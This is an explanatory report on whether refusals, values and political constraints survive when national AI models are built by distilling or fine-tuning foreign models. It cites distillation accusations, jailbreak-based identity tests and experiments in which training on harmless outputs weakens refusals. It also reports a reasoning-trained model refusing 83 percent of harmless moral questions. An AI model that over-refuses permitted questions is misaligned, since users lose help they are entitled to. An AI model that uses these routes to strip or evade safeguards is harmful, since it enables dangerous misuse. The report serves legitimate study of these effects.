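# What happens to safety behavior when national AI models are built by imitating foreign ones

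## How one AI model imitates another, and what safety behavior is

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies and institutions in many countries build national models, which they present as their country's own. Building one from scratch takes enormous amounts of text and computing power, but a developer can save much of both by drawing on a model already built abroad. Chinese developers have done this with American models, and developers outside China have often done it with Chinese ones.

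The developer wants the foreign model's ability to write fluently, produce working code and do mathematics correctly. But a chat model also has trained habits, such as refusing to explain how to build a bomb, favoring certain answers to moral questions and, in some countries, avoiding certain political subjects. Whether the developer's model also picks up these habits depends on how the foreign model learned them and on which part of that model the developer takes.

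### How developers make a chat model

Developers start with pretraining. They gather a vast collection of web pages, books and computer code, and the model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Each round of prediction adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of building a model family at the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, where pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not consistently answer questions.

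Developers supply that habit through fine-tuning, which trains the base model further on a smaller, chosen set of prompts paired with good answers. Preference training usually follows. Each prompt comes with two answers, one marked as better, and training makes the better one more likely relative to the other.

These later stages once took very little computation compared with pretraining. According to *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026), pretraining OpenAI's GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, a unit of total computation, while turning a model of that size into the instruction-following InstructGPT took 4.9 for fine-tuning and 60 for preference training. Together, those two stages used less than 2 percent as much computation as pretraining. The share has grown since. For the largest Olmo 3 reasoning model, pretraining and its extensions took about 47 days and everything afterwards took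 about nine.

Safety training uses the same method with different examples. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes a recipe in which the model itself writes several answers to each harmful prompt. If these include both a natural refusal and an unsafe answer, the refusal becomes the preferred answer and the unsafe one becomes the rejected answer. The researchers also mix in ordinary instructions, because the safety data alone would pair short requests almost entirely with refusals.

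General preference training can't replace this step, because users can prefer answers with harmful content (*Suan*, 2026). Developers therefore often score safety separately. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this for its reasoning model R1 (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). It assembled 106,000 prompts with model-written answers, labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and trained a second model on the labels. DeepSeek then used that model's scores as rewards when training R1.

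Pretraining also affects safety behavior. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) trained several models of about 7 billion parameters on different pretraining text, put them all through the same fine-tuning and preference training, and then tested them with multiple-choice questions about how an AI system should act. Under one standard instruction, the model with unaltered pretraining text picked the misaligned option 41 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for a model whose pretraining included extra text about well-behaved AI. The test measures stated choices rather than refusals, but it shows that the later training did not erase the effect of the pretraining text.

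Finally, a company that offers its model to the public usually adds service filters, which are software outside the model that blocks or replaces answers. DeepSeek's filters can retract a reply after a second model has reviewed it. Because filters are not part of the weights, someone who downloads the model does not get them.

### Three ways to draw on a foreign model

The most discussed way to imitate a foreign model is to train another model, the student, on the answers that the foreign model, the teacher, gives to a developer's prompts. This is called distillation. Much distillation is routine and happens inside one company. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes it in the published recipes of Google's Gemma 3, DeepSeek-V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, among others. The disputed cases involve distilling a rival's model in breach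 of its terms of use, which US developers have accused several Chinese firms of doing. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, calls this adversarial distillation.

A developer that distills a rival's model through a paid service gets only text. It cannot see the teacher's probabilities or internal workings, as *SODA* (2026) notes of commercial models such as GPT-5 and Claude. A company that owns the teacher can train the student to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, but an outsider sees only the token the teacher produced. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) shows that distillation in this case reduces mathematically to ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers.

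A model can also learn from another model's answers without its developer ever prompting that model. Guo and colleagues write that DeepSeek pretrained R1's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI models, and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek has an interest in this account because it has been accused of deliberate copying, but the mechanism is plausible and would affect anyone who pretrains on recent web text.

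A developer can also start from open weights, the published parameters of a foreign model, and train them further. The new model starts with everything the foreign model learned in training, including its refusals and any political constraints, but without the service filters. The choice of version matters because a finished chat model has usually been through safety training and a base model has not. A base version is not always available. According to Ettinger and colleagues, the Chinese company Alibaba released its 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model without one, so anyone who builds on it also inherits Alibaba's later training. A developer can also combine one company's weights with another's outputs. DeepSeek, for example, fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen models and the American company Meta's Llama models on reasoning text from its own R1 model.

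In the most distant form of borrowing, a developer copies only the architecture, the published design of the network, and trains new weights. *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, a model card from the Russian bank Sber, lists the same main components that Guo and colleagues list for DeepSeek-V3. Both models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, save memory with a compressed form of attention, and are trained to predict several future tokens at once. They are also close in size, with 702 billion parameters in Sber's model and 671 billion in DeepSeek's. But Sber trained its model from scratch on its own corpus. Refusals and opinions are not part of an architecture, so any safety behavior GigaChat has must come from Sber's training text and methods.

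GigaChat may still have learned from the outputs of foreign models. Sber's corpus includes about 5.5 trillion tokens of synthetic material, such as questions and answers generated from source documents, and the model card does not name the models that produced it.

### What a student learns from a teacher's answers

When a developer has only the teacher's text, training comes down to one formula. In the standard form that Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, also uses, the student's training solves

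$$\min_{\theta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p_{\theta}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $n$ is the number of prompt-and-answer pairs the developer has collected, $x_i$ is the prompt in the $i$-th pair, and $y_i$ is the teacher's answer to it. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the student's parameters, the numbers that training can change, and $p_{\theta}(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the student with those parameters would answer $x_i$ with exactly $y_i$.

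The negative logarithm turns this probability into a penalty. The penalty is zero if the student is certain to give the teacher's answer, 0.69 if the chance is one half, and 4.6 if it is one in a hundred. Since a model writes token by token, the penalty for an answer is the sum of the penalties for its tokens. For example, a three-token answer with token probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36 and a penalty of 1.02. The sign $\sum$ adds up the penalties for all $n$ pairs, and $\min_{\theta}$ means that training searches for the parameters that make the total as small as possible.

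Suppose a developer collects 100,000 exchanges in which a foreign chat model helps users with coding tasks, such as repairing a loop or sorting a list. None of the requests is harmful. The sum then has 100,000 terms, all about code.

Two versions of the student could give the same probabilities to all 100,000 coding answers but respond differently to a prompt outside the collection, such as a request for instructions to make nerve gas. The first might refuse that request 99 times in 100 and the second once in 100. Their totals would still be identical because no term in the sum involves that request, so the formula does not favor the safe version. If the developer adds 1,000 exchanges in which the teacher refuses something dangerous, the sum gains 1,000 terms that shrink as the student becomes more likely to refuse, and the two totals will normally differ.

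Coding data can still affect refusals, because the same parameters produce the code and the reply about nerve gas, and changing them for one purpose can unintentionally change the other. A student that began as a base model may never acquire firm refusals from such data, while one that began as a finished chat model may keep its refusals or lose some of them. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) describes the effect on refusals as an open question for students that learn only from a teacher's harmless answers, and only experiments can settle it.

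Someone imitating a model could easily miss the safety portion of its training data. For example, the fine-tuning data for the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model contains about 2.27 million examples, of which roughly 669,000 concern coding and 90,000, or 4 percent, concern safety. Someone who collected answers to only the coding prompts would have a large, useful dataset with none of the safety examples.

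The Frontier Model Forum goes further and asserts that models that copy advanced coding skills learn little, if any, of their source's safety training. The formula explains why that could happen, but the finished student isn't necessarily unsafe. It may have kept refusals from its own starting model or gained them from its developer's later work. The Forum's brief gives no measurements to support the claim, and the Forum's members include companies that want to stop others from copying their models.

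A close general resemblance between student and teacher also does not show that the student learned the teacher's refusals. Hasan fine-tuned students on answers from Qwen and Llama teachers and compared the results on 5,000 varied prompts. For the Qwen pair, similarity of meaning rose from 0.788 to 0.862, where 1 is the closest match. Another model, asked to pick out the teacher's answer, still did better than chance, though its advantage over chance fell by about half. Hasan observes that two chatbots can agree on the facts and still differ in what they refuse.

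### Refusals, values and political constraints

"Safety" is a loose word for what a student might inherit, and it covers behaviors that need separate treatment.

In a harm refusal, a model declines a request because an answer could help someone cause injury or commit a crime. The nerve gas request is a clear example, and developers in most countries want their models to refuse it, even if they disagree about other things.

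Expressed values appear in the answers a model does give. If a user asks whether a woman should turn down a job abroad to look after her elderly father, the model may stress duty to family or her right to choose her own life. Neither answer is dangerous, and a model could give either one without following a rule.

A political constraint is a tendency, created by training or filtering, to refuse, evade or slant answers on politically sensitive subjects. Refusing to say what happened around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, or giving a stock reply, is hard censorship. Describing the events but leaving out the killing of protesters is soft censorship, which is harder to detect because it looks like an ordinary answer.

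Developers do not always keep these apart. The instructions for DeepSeek's service filter, which Guo and colleagues reprint, list eleven standards together. One forbids advice on making weapons or drugs. Another requires replies to conform to "universal values" and avoid discrimination. A third requires compliance with local policies, laws and regulations, and a fourth bars teaching people how to get around network restrictions. A reply that breaks any of them counts as unsafe. Published safety scores can be just as mixed. Guo and colleagues attribute R1's weak result on HarmBench, a widely used safety test, to questions about intellectual property, such as requests for copyrighted song lyrics.

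Harm refusals and political constraints appear only when someone asks about particular subjects, so a collection of coding exchanges will contain almost no examples of either. Values, however, can affect any advice. A developer who copies a broad range of everyday conversations may therefore copy the teacher model's values without intending to, but very few of its refusals.

### What can happen to a behavior

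Each of these behaviors can carry over, so that the new model refuses, slants its answers or evades as the foreign one does. It can also weaken, so that the new model answers requests its teacher or starting model would have declined. Or the national developer can replace it, through its own training or service filters, to suit local law and taste.

Imitation can have different outcomes for different behaviors in the same model, and a developer may intend this. The Allen Institute had DeepSeek's R1 write answers to its safety prompts for Olmo 3, so an American model learned some of its safety behavior from a Chinese teacher. The institute also discarded examples whose reasoning reflected Chinese political values. It evidently expected a model to learn political values from its teacher's text too, but this precaution doesn't show how often that happens.

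The finished model's answers rarely show where a safety behavior came from. If a Russian model built on Chinese weights declines a question about a protest, the Chinese developer may have trained that refusal, or the Russian one may have added it. To find out, a tester has to know which model the Russian developer started from and ask it the same question with no service filter in the way.

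## Which national models were built from foreign ones

Developers who adapt open weights often name the starting model when they publish their own, and anyone can then compare the two. Distillation is harder to establish because the teacher's owner doesn't normally publish who sent which prompts, and the student's developer doesn't normally publish what went into the training data. The evidence on China therefore consists mostly of accusations by American companies and agencies, while the evidence on Russia and most other countries comes from the developers.

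### American accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published its first disclosure, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of conducting more than 16 million exchanges (one request and one reply each) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so this use broke its regional restrictions as well as its terms of service.

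In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese developers and gave much larger numbers.

| Developer | Exchanges disclosed in February 2026 | Exchanges disclosed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen models) | not named | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
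| Zhipu, or Z.ai (GLM) | not named | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | not named | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no new count |
| SenseTime | not named | no count |

The totals cover different periods, so they do not show who copied most intensively. Alibaba's traffic averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day over the three months, with a peak of nearly 3 million. DeepSeek's averaged roughly 860,000 a day, but over only two weeks. SenseTime bought at least some of its material from vendors who had saved other people's conversations with Claude.

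Anthropic is well placed to know who sent the requests. In the February cases, it relied on network addresses, data attached to the requests and reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic can see less of what happened to the answers afterwards, but it states that Alibaba turned them into fine-tuning data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It may have learned some of this from the requests themselves, because several of the accused companies also used Claude to help with their AI development. SenseTime, for example, used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor training runs.

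Neither disclosure includes the underlying logs, so outsiders cannot check the attributions. Anthropic also has a stake in the claims, because it competes with the companies it accuses and it argues that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported.

The US government made a broader accusation in September. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. It says the models they distilled include GPT, Gemini and Grok models as well as Claude. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

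The agencies also identify which foreign models were used to train some national ones. They report, for instance, that Moonshot used answers from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 and answers from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But the dates in their account of DeepSeek are inconsistent. According to NSA, CISA and FBI, DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 on material it took from twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek did release later versions of R1 and V3 under the same names, which could explain some of the entries, but nobody outside Anthropic was using Sonnet 4.5 in mid-2025. The agencies may have good intelligence about the traffic and have written it up carelessly. Either way, their list is not a reliable record of which models were used to train any particular DeepSeek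 model.

The accounts agree much more closely on what the companies wanted, which was mainly coding, reasoning and agentic skill (the ability to carry out long tasks with software tools). Alibaba's requests in the summer concentrated on software engineering, long multi-step tasks and the low-level code that runs computations on chips. The agencies also list customer service dialogue for Alibaba and creative writing for DeepSeek. Neither Anthropic nor the agencies describe any company trying to copy a teacher model's refusals or opinions, except for DeepSeek, which used Claude to write politically safe answers.

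Before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu tried to get cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable. Anthropic reports that Fable's safeguards thwarted the attempt and that Zhipu's staff then switched to models they considered less guarded. A developer that chooses teacher models this way will collect few refusals, whatever safety training those models had.

Another practice could have carried over more of Claude's general behavior. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling them, showed them Claude's replies and saved exchanges for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Because customers ask about many subjects, these exchanges could include Claude's advice on personal and moral questions and some of its refusals, although DeepSeek mostly selected people who were using coding tools. Researchers who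 tested Kimi or DeepSeek through the companies' own services in those months may also have been testing Claude instead.

### Models that call themselves Claude or ChatGPT

Researchers without access to anyone's records can still test the student model by asking it questions. If a model was trained on many of ChatGPT's answers, some of them may include ChatGPT's name, and the model may repeat that name as its own. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) turned this into a test in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*. They started with 50 prompts containing questions such as which company had developed the model. They put the questions inside jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse, and used software to keep improving the prompts that worked. Another model then compared each reply with the facts. The "strict score" is the share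 of attempts in which the tested model identified itself as another known system.

Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, Alibaba's Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave the most suspicious replies. Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 both had strict scores of 0.25, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao made almost no false claims. Qwen-Max used Claude's name in 32 percent of its false claims. Some of those replies also resisted the jailbreak as Claude does, first declining to play a role and then giving its name. Lee and colleagues conclude that Qwen-Max had absorbed much of Claude's safety training. Similar wording in jailbreak transcripts is weak evidence for so broad a conclusion, but it hints that a model can pick up another model's refusal habits along with its name.

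Web pages containing chatbot answers can teach a model to call itself ChatGPT even if its developer never prompted ChatGPT, which weakens the test. A false claim is evidence of distillation only if distilled models make such claims more often than other models do, and the study's own comparisons cast doubt on that. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.288, higher than Qwen-Max, while the fine-tuned version scored 0.082. Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 scored 0.211 as a base model and zero after fine-tuning.

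The test also missed a known case of distillation. Lee and colleagues describe Microsoft's Phi-4 as explicitly designed for distillation from GPT, but it did not get the highest score. Its answers mostly named Microsoft as its developer, or Microsoft together with OpenAI, apparently because Microsoft had carefully chosen the training data about who developed it.

Lee and colleagues also measured how closely each model's answers resembled those of GPT-4o, on a scale from 1 to 5. DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.10 and Qwen-Max 4.17, compared with 3.63 for Llama 3.1 and 4.24 for an earlier version of GPT-4o. DeepSeek also fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on R1's answers. On mathematics problems, that model scored 3.78 for resemblance to R1 and 3.76 for resemblance to OpenAI's o1-preview, perhaps because R1 and o1-preview resemble each other. Since the scores barely differ even when the source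 of the training answers is known, they cannot identify the source when it is unknown.

More recent models also claim false identities. Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, held 90 or 120 conversations with each of 16 models and asked about identity indirectly. One prompt had the model complete a museum label written about it fifty years from now. MiniMax-M2.5 directly claimed a false identity in 82 percent of conversations, Qwen3.5-Plus in 74 percent, StepFun's Step-3.5-Flash in 66 percent and Kimi K2.5 in 61 percent. Models that named the wrong company usually named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The rates for the OpenAI, xAI and Meta models in the test were near zero.

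All four of those high-scoring models come from companies that the US agencies accuse of distillation. Web text alone does not easily explain this, since every developer can use it. But the four companies may have put less effort into teaching their models their own names. The next versions support this second explanation, as the rate fell to 14 percent for Qwen3.6-Plus and 11 percent for Kimi K2.6. If the rate measured distillation, the drop would mean that Alibaba had nearly stopped distilling, but Anthropic lists Qwen 3.6 among the models that learned from Claude. Krishna and Jain suspect that newer versions had stronger training about identity, and they call their results correlative. They also reached the models through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to other companies, so they could not rule out that some replies came from a different model.

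A model's claims about its identity are useful for deciding which models to investigate, but they cannot show that a developer copied a particular teacher model. A developer can also remove these claims with a little extra fine-tuning.

### How much the copying mattered

The Chinese government rejects the American accusations. DeepSeek says OpenAI's answers reached R1's base model through ordinary web pages, which would explain many false identity claims without any deliberate copying. But DeepSeek was describing the pretraining of one model, and it did so before the traffic that Anthropic counted in 2026.

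Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who worked on Olmo 3, accepts that the copying happened but doubts that it explains much of the Chinese companies' progress. Lambert makes this argument in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a response to Anthropic's February disclosure. Lambert considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter and probably the work of a small team. The MiniMax and Moonshot traffic was more serious. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, it would total 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with about 20 billion in one of Olmo 3's fine-tuning sets.

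Even so, Lambert does not consider distillation a crucial factor, for two main reasons. First, volume is a crude measure of how much distillation helps, because a strong teacher's answers sometimes make a student model worse, and finding out which ones help is a research problem. Second, the best models also need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training rewards the successful attempts. The model has to produce those attempts itself, which takes most of the computing power, so a company cannot substitute text from Claude.

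Lambert's point about DeepSeek is out of date, because the September figures show 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks, about 80 times the earlier total. At Lambert's rate of tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. Alibaba probably trained on far fewer, because long coding sessions repeat much of their text from one request to the next, and companies also used Claude for routine tasks. Zhipu, for example, used most of its 3.4 million exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

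The argument about reinforcement learning is stronger, but companies also used Claude as a judge. DeepSeek had it grade answers against set criteria, and Zhipu and Xiaomi had it assess the quality of outputs. If a company uses such grades as rewards, its model can learn to produce answers that Claude grades highly without training on any text Claude wrote.

Lambert and the agencies disagree about where Chinese models got their abilities. Even if Lambert is right, the copying could still have affected safety, because teaching a model refusals and values takes far less data than teaching it abilities. A few hundred thousand answers may add little to a model's skill at mathematics and still change how it responds to a request for help with a weapon. Anthropic asserts that Claude's safeguards do not transfer to models that distill it, but it cannot establish this from its traffic records.

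### Russia

Some Russian developers have openly built on Chinese models. T-Bank, an online bank, based its T-pro models on Alibaba's Qwen. It made the first version by continuing to pretrain Qwen 2.5 on mostly Russian text, according to *T-pro-it-1.0*. That version scored 90.2 on a Russian conversation benchmark, compared with 74.5 for Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter chat model, but did slightly worse on a test of Python programming.

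*T-pro-it-2.0* names Qwen3-32B as the exact starting model for the second version. Qwen3-32B has no base version to build on, so T-Bank must have started from the finished chat model, including whatever refusals and political constraints Alibaba had trained into it. T-Bank then trained it on 40 billion tokens of instruction data, among other material. The bank makes no promise about which of these refusals and constraints survived, and it warns users that they are responsible for any further training and oversight needed to make the model's answers ethical and safe. Both sets of weights are public, so a tester can ask both models the same questions to see what changed.

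Yandex, Russia's largest search company, is harder to classify because it uses the name Alice AI for several models. LLM Reference's *Alice AI Models by Yandex*, a third-party catalogue, says the main one, Alice AI LLM, started from open-source weights and then went through full pretraining and fine-tuning on Yandex's own data. The catalogue does not name the starting model and is a weak source for this claim. If it is right, the assistant that Yandex presents as Russian was built from a foreign model, or at least from one made outside Yandex, and nobody can test what it inherited until Yandex names that model.

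In September 2026 Yandex published the weights of a different model, Alice AI Foundation LLM, which has 80 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Яндекс открыл 80-миллиардную языковую модель, обученную с нуля*, reports that Yandex trained it without starting from anyone else's weights. A company spokesperson went further, saying it contained no foreign third-party components, according to *俄Yandex互联网公司开发出大语言模型Alice AI Foundation LLM* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

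These statements describe the new release, not the assistant that Russians were already using. The release is an experimental base model on which Yandex is testing designs for a future reasoning model, according to Открытые системы's *Яндекс разместил в открытом доступе свою новую ИИ-модель* (2026). Training from scratch also does not rule out that the model learned from text that foreign models wrote.

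Sber has published stronger evidence of independence for the successor to GigaChat 3.1. *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* describes a smaller network of 432 billion parameters that departs from the earlier DeepSeek-like layout by using a new mixture of attention methods. Sber has also released the base model and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, so outsiders can follow how the model developed without relying on the company's account.

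The sources of GigaChat's synthetic training text and some of its preferences remain unclear. According to *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, other models judged the examples that Sber used for fine-tuning and preference training. Sber does not name these models, which may be its own. If they were Chinese or American, then foreign models influenced which answers GigaChat learned to prefer.

Many Russian businesses use Chinese models directly instead of the national ones. Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026), citing the business daily Kommersant, reports that Yandex's own models handled 54 percent of the tokens on Yandex AI Studio, the company's cloud platform for business customers, in the first half of 2026. Qwen handled 21.2 percent, DeepSeek 13.5 percent and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 7.5 percent. Yandex Cloud reports more than 597 billion commercial tokens for the same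 period, so the Chinese models, Qwen and DeepSeek, handled roughly 200 billion if the shares apply to that total.

MWS Cloud, which belongs to the telecoms company MTS, reported that use of Chinese models in those six months was 11 times the figure for all of 2025. Cloud.ru gave no breakdown but told Kommersant that a significant portion of its demand was for Chinese models. Chinese models cost less than American models of similar quality, and sanctions make American services hard to pay for. Through these platforms, any refusals or political constraints in the Chinese weights can reach Russian users even if no Russian developer has copied anything.

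### Kazakhstan, the United Arab Emirates and South Korea

Researchers at Nazarbayev University built KazLLM, Kazakhstan's national model, on the American company Meta's Llama 3.1. They published the larger version as LLama-3.1-KazLLM-1.0-70B.

In the United Arab Emirates, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and the technology group G42 released a reasoning model called K2 Think in 2025. Its developers said they started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. They used the base version, so K2 Think had less of Alibaba's safety training to inherit than T-Bank's model, which was built from Qwen3-32B. For K2 Think's second version, they switched to a model the university had trained itself.

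South Korean developers have also used Alibaba's Qwen models. SK Telecom built its A.X 4.0 model on Qwen 2.5. Naver used only a Qwen vision encoder in one of its models, the component that converts images into a form a language model can process. In January 2026 the South Korean government dropped Naver from its national model competition over that encoder. But a vision encoder has little to do with which written requests a model refuses, so a model can fail a test of national origin without inheriting much foreign safety behavior.

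### The response in Washington

American policy has addressed the copying of American models but not the wider borrowing from China. According to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested outputs from OpenAI's models. The White House issued a memorandum on distillation in April 2026, House members introduced a bill on it, H.R. 8283, and senators heard testimony about it. In their September advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American companies detect the traffic, share intelligence about it and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altered answers would also change what a student model inherits, because it would learn from a version of the teacher that ordinary users never see. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, thinks distillation is almost impossible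 to block completely while companies sell access to their best models, and expects limits on chip sales to have far more effect.

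## Experiments on whether refusals of harmful requests carry over

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that models built through illicit distillation were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards. By September it stated that the safeguards "do not transfer". It also claimed that a model distilled from a frontier model can help someone achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking, even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. Anthropic cites its own research for the claim about dangerous capabilities but gives no data, and it describes no experiment to support the claim about safeguards.

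Part of the first claim is true by definition, because Anthropic's safeguards include filters outside the model, which nobody can copy by training on Claude's answers. But Claude's trained refusals appear in the text it writes, so a student model could in principle learn them.

*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) gives some support to the claim about dangerous capability. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write detailed answers to harmless chemistry prompts, about 9.7 million tokens in all, and fine-tuned an open-source model on them. The model became better at giving instructions for extremely harmful tasks. But all the training text was about chemistry, so the experiment doesn't show that copied coding sessions would have the same effect. It also can't show whether refusals carry over, because the open-source model's refusals had been removed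 before the fine-tuning.

Experiments test whether a student model learns to refuse harmful requests if it starts as a base model, or keeps refusing them if it starts as a finished chat model. Researchers often describe both failures as a loss of safety, which makes their results look more alike than they are.

### A medical model with few refusals to lose

*Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* reports the experiment closest to Anthropic's first claim. The teacher was Meditron-7B, a medical model, and the student was Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The researchers sent Meditron 48,000 questions from public medical datasets and trained the student on 25,000 of the answers, at a cost of about $12. They used LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The questions were ordinary medical ones, so the student saw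 few refusals, if any.

The researchers then gave the teacher, the student and the untuned Llama model 50 harmful prompts, including one on forging a medical license and another on weaponizing botulinum toxin. Llama Guard, an automated classifier, marked 43 of the student's answers as unsafe, compared with 33 of the teacher's and 23 of the untuned model's. On 5,000 machine-written harmful prompts, the student again had the highest unsafe rate, though by a smaller margin, at 65 percent compared with 49 percent for the teacher and 48 percent for the untuned model.

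The results support a weaker conclusion than the researchers' claim that the student kept its teacher's usefulness while its safety collapsed. The untuned Llama model failed to refuse 78 percent of the 50 prompts, so it had little safety to lose. The teacher, Meditron, was also a poor source of safe behavior. The student and Meditron received the same verdict on 40 of the 50 prompts. Given the totals, this means that the student answered unsafely wherever Meditron did and on ten further prompts. Much of the student's deterioration could therefore be accurate imitation of an unsafe teacher.

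The scoring is also inconsistent. The researchers counted only seven of Meditron's replies to the harmful prompts (14 percent) as substantive answers, but Llama Guard marked 33 as unsafe. At least 26 replies were therefore scored as both refusals and harmful answers. Either the researchers counted too many replies as refusals or Llama Guard was too strict.

The evidence that the student acquired Meditron's medical ability is also weak. On one measure of similarity in meaning, the trained student was less similar to Meditron than the untuned model was (0.416 against 0.495). On another, it was slightly more similar (0.348 against 0.320). The study shows that cheap training on harmless answers can produce a more dangerous model, but it doesn't clearly show ability carrying over without refusals.

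### Harmless training data and models that already refuse

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, started with student models that had already been through safety training. For each of the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, they used a larger chat model as the teacher and a smaller one, with 2 to 3 billion parameters, as the student. They trained the students on about 15,000 harmless instructions with reference answers. Half of the training signal came from those answers and half from the probabilities the teacher assigned to each token.

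The researchers also varied the format of the training examples. Chat models normally receive conversations with special markers that separate the user's words from the model's reply. The training examples had these markers in one condition and were plain text in the other. The researchers then tested all the students with harmful requests in the normal chat format. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on the test where each student deteriorated most.

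| Student and test | Original student | Distilled, plain text | Distilled, chat markers | No teacher, chat markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% | 22.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% | 31.9% |

The students in the last column learned only from the reference answers, with no teacher. Gemma and Qwen lost about as much safety this way as through distillation, although Llama lost less. So at least part of the damage comes from further training in general. A developer who fine-tunes a finished foreign chat model on harmless local text could weaken its refusals without copying another model's answers.

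The effect of the format is harder to interpret. When Budathoki and colleagues gave the markers to only one of the two Gemma models, attack success on SORRY-Bench stayed between 17 and 18 percent. It rose to 51 percent only when both models had them. The researchers argue that the student's format matters more than the teacher's, but these results suggest that the combination matters. The students trained with markers also followed ordinary instructions better, so a developer who checks only for usefulness would tend to pick the less safe version.

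### Students that learn to reason from a stronger model

Much of the disputed copying concerns reasoning, and reasoning training seems to weaken refusals. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families. On a set of adversarial harmful prompts, 80 percent of attacks failed against the chat models, but only 20 percent failed against versions distilled from stronger reasoning models. Conversion to reasoning models also raised accuracy on a standard mathematics test from 50 to 71 percent.

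Besides distillation, the study tested fine-tuning on written-out reasoning and reinforcement learning, which doesn't need text from a teacher model. These two methods also made the models' language more toxic. On neutral instructions, toxicity scores rose from 18 percent to 42 percent after fine-tuning and to 31 percent after reinforcement learning. Training for reasoning can therefore make a model more toxic even when it doesn't involve imitating another model.

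The fine-tuned models also refused 83 percent of short moral questions with no harmful intent, up from 0.5 percent, and the accuracy of their moral judgments fell by more than half. A high refusal rate alone therefore doesn't show that a model is safe.

Tests of DeepSeek's distilled models gave milder results. DeepSeek made these six models by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers, using about 800,000 examples. Researchers at the telecoms company China Unicom tested them on Chinese safety questions (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, 2025). On multiple-choice questions about recognizing risky content, four of the six scored lower than the corresponding chat models from Alibaba and Meta, and two scored higher. The biggest drop was from 91.6 to 81.9 percent, for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

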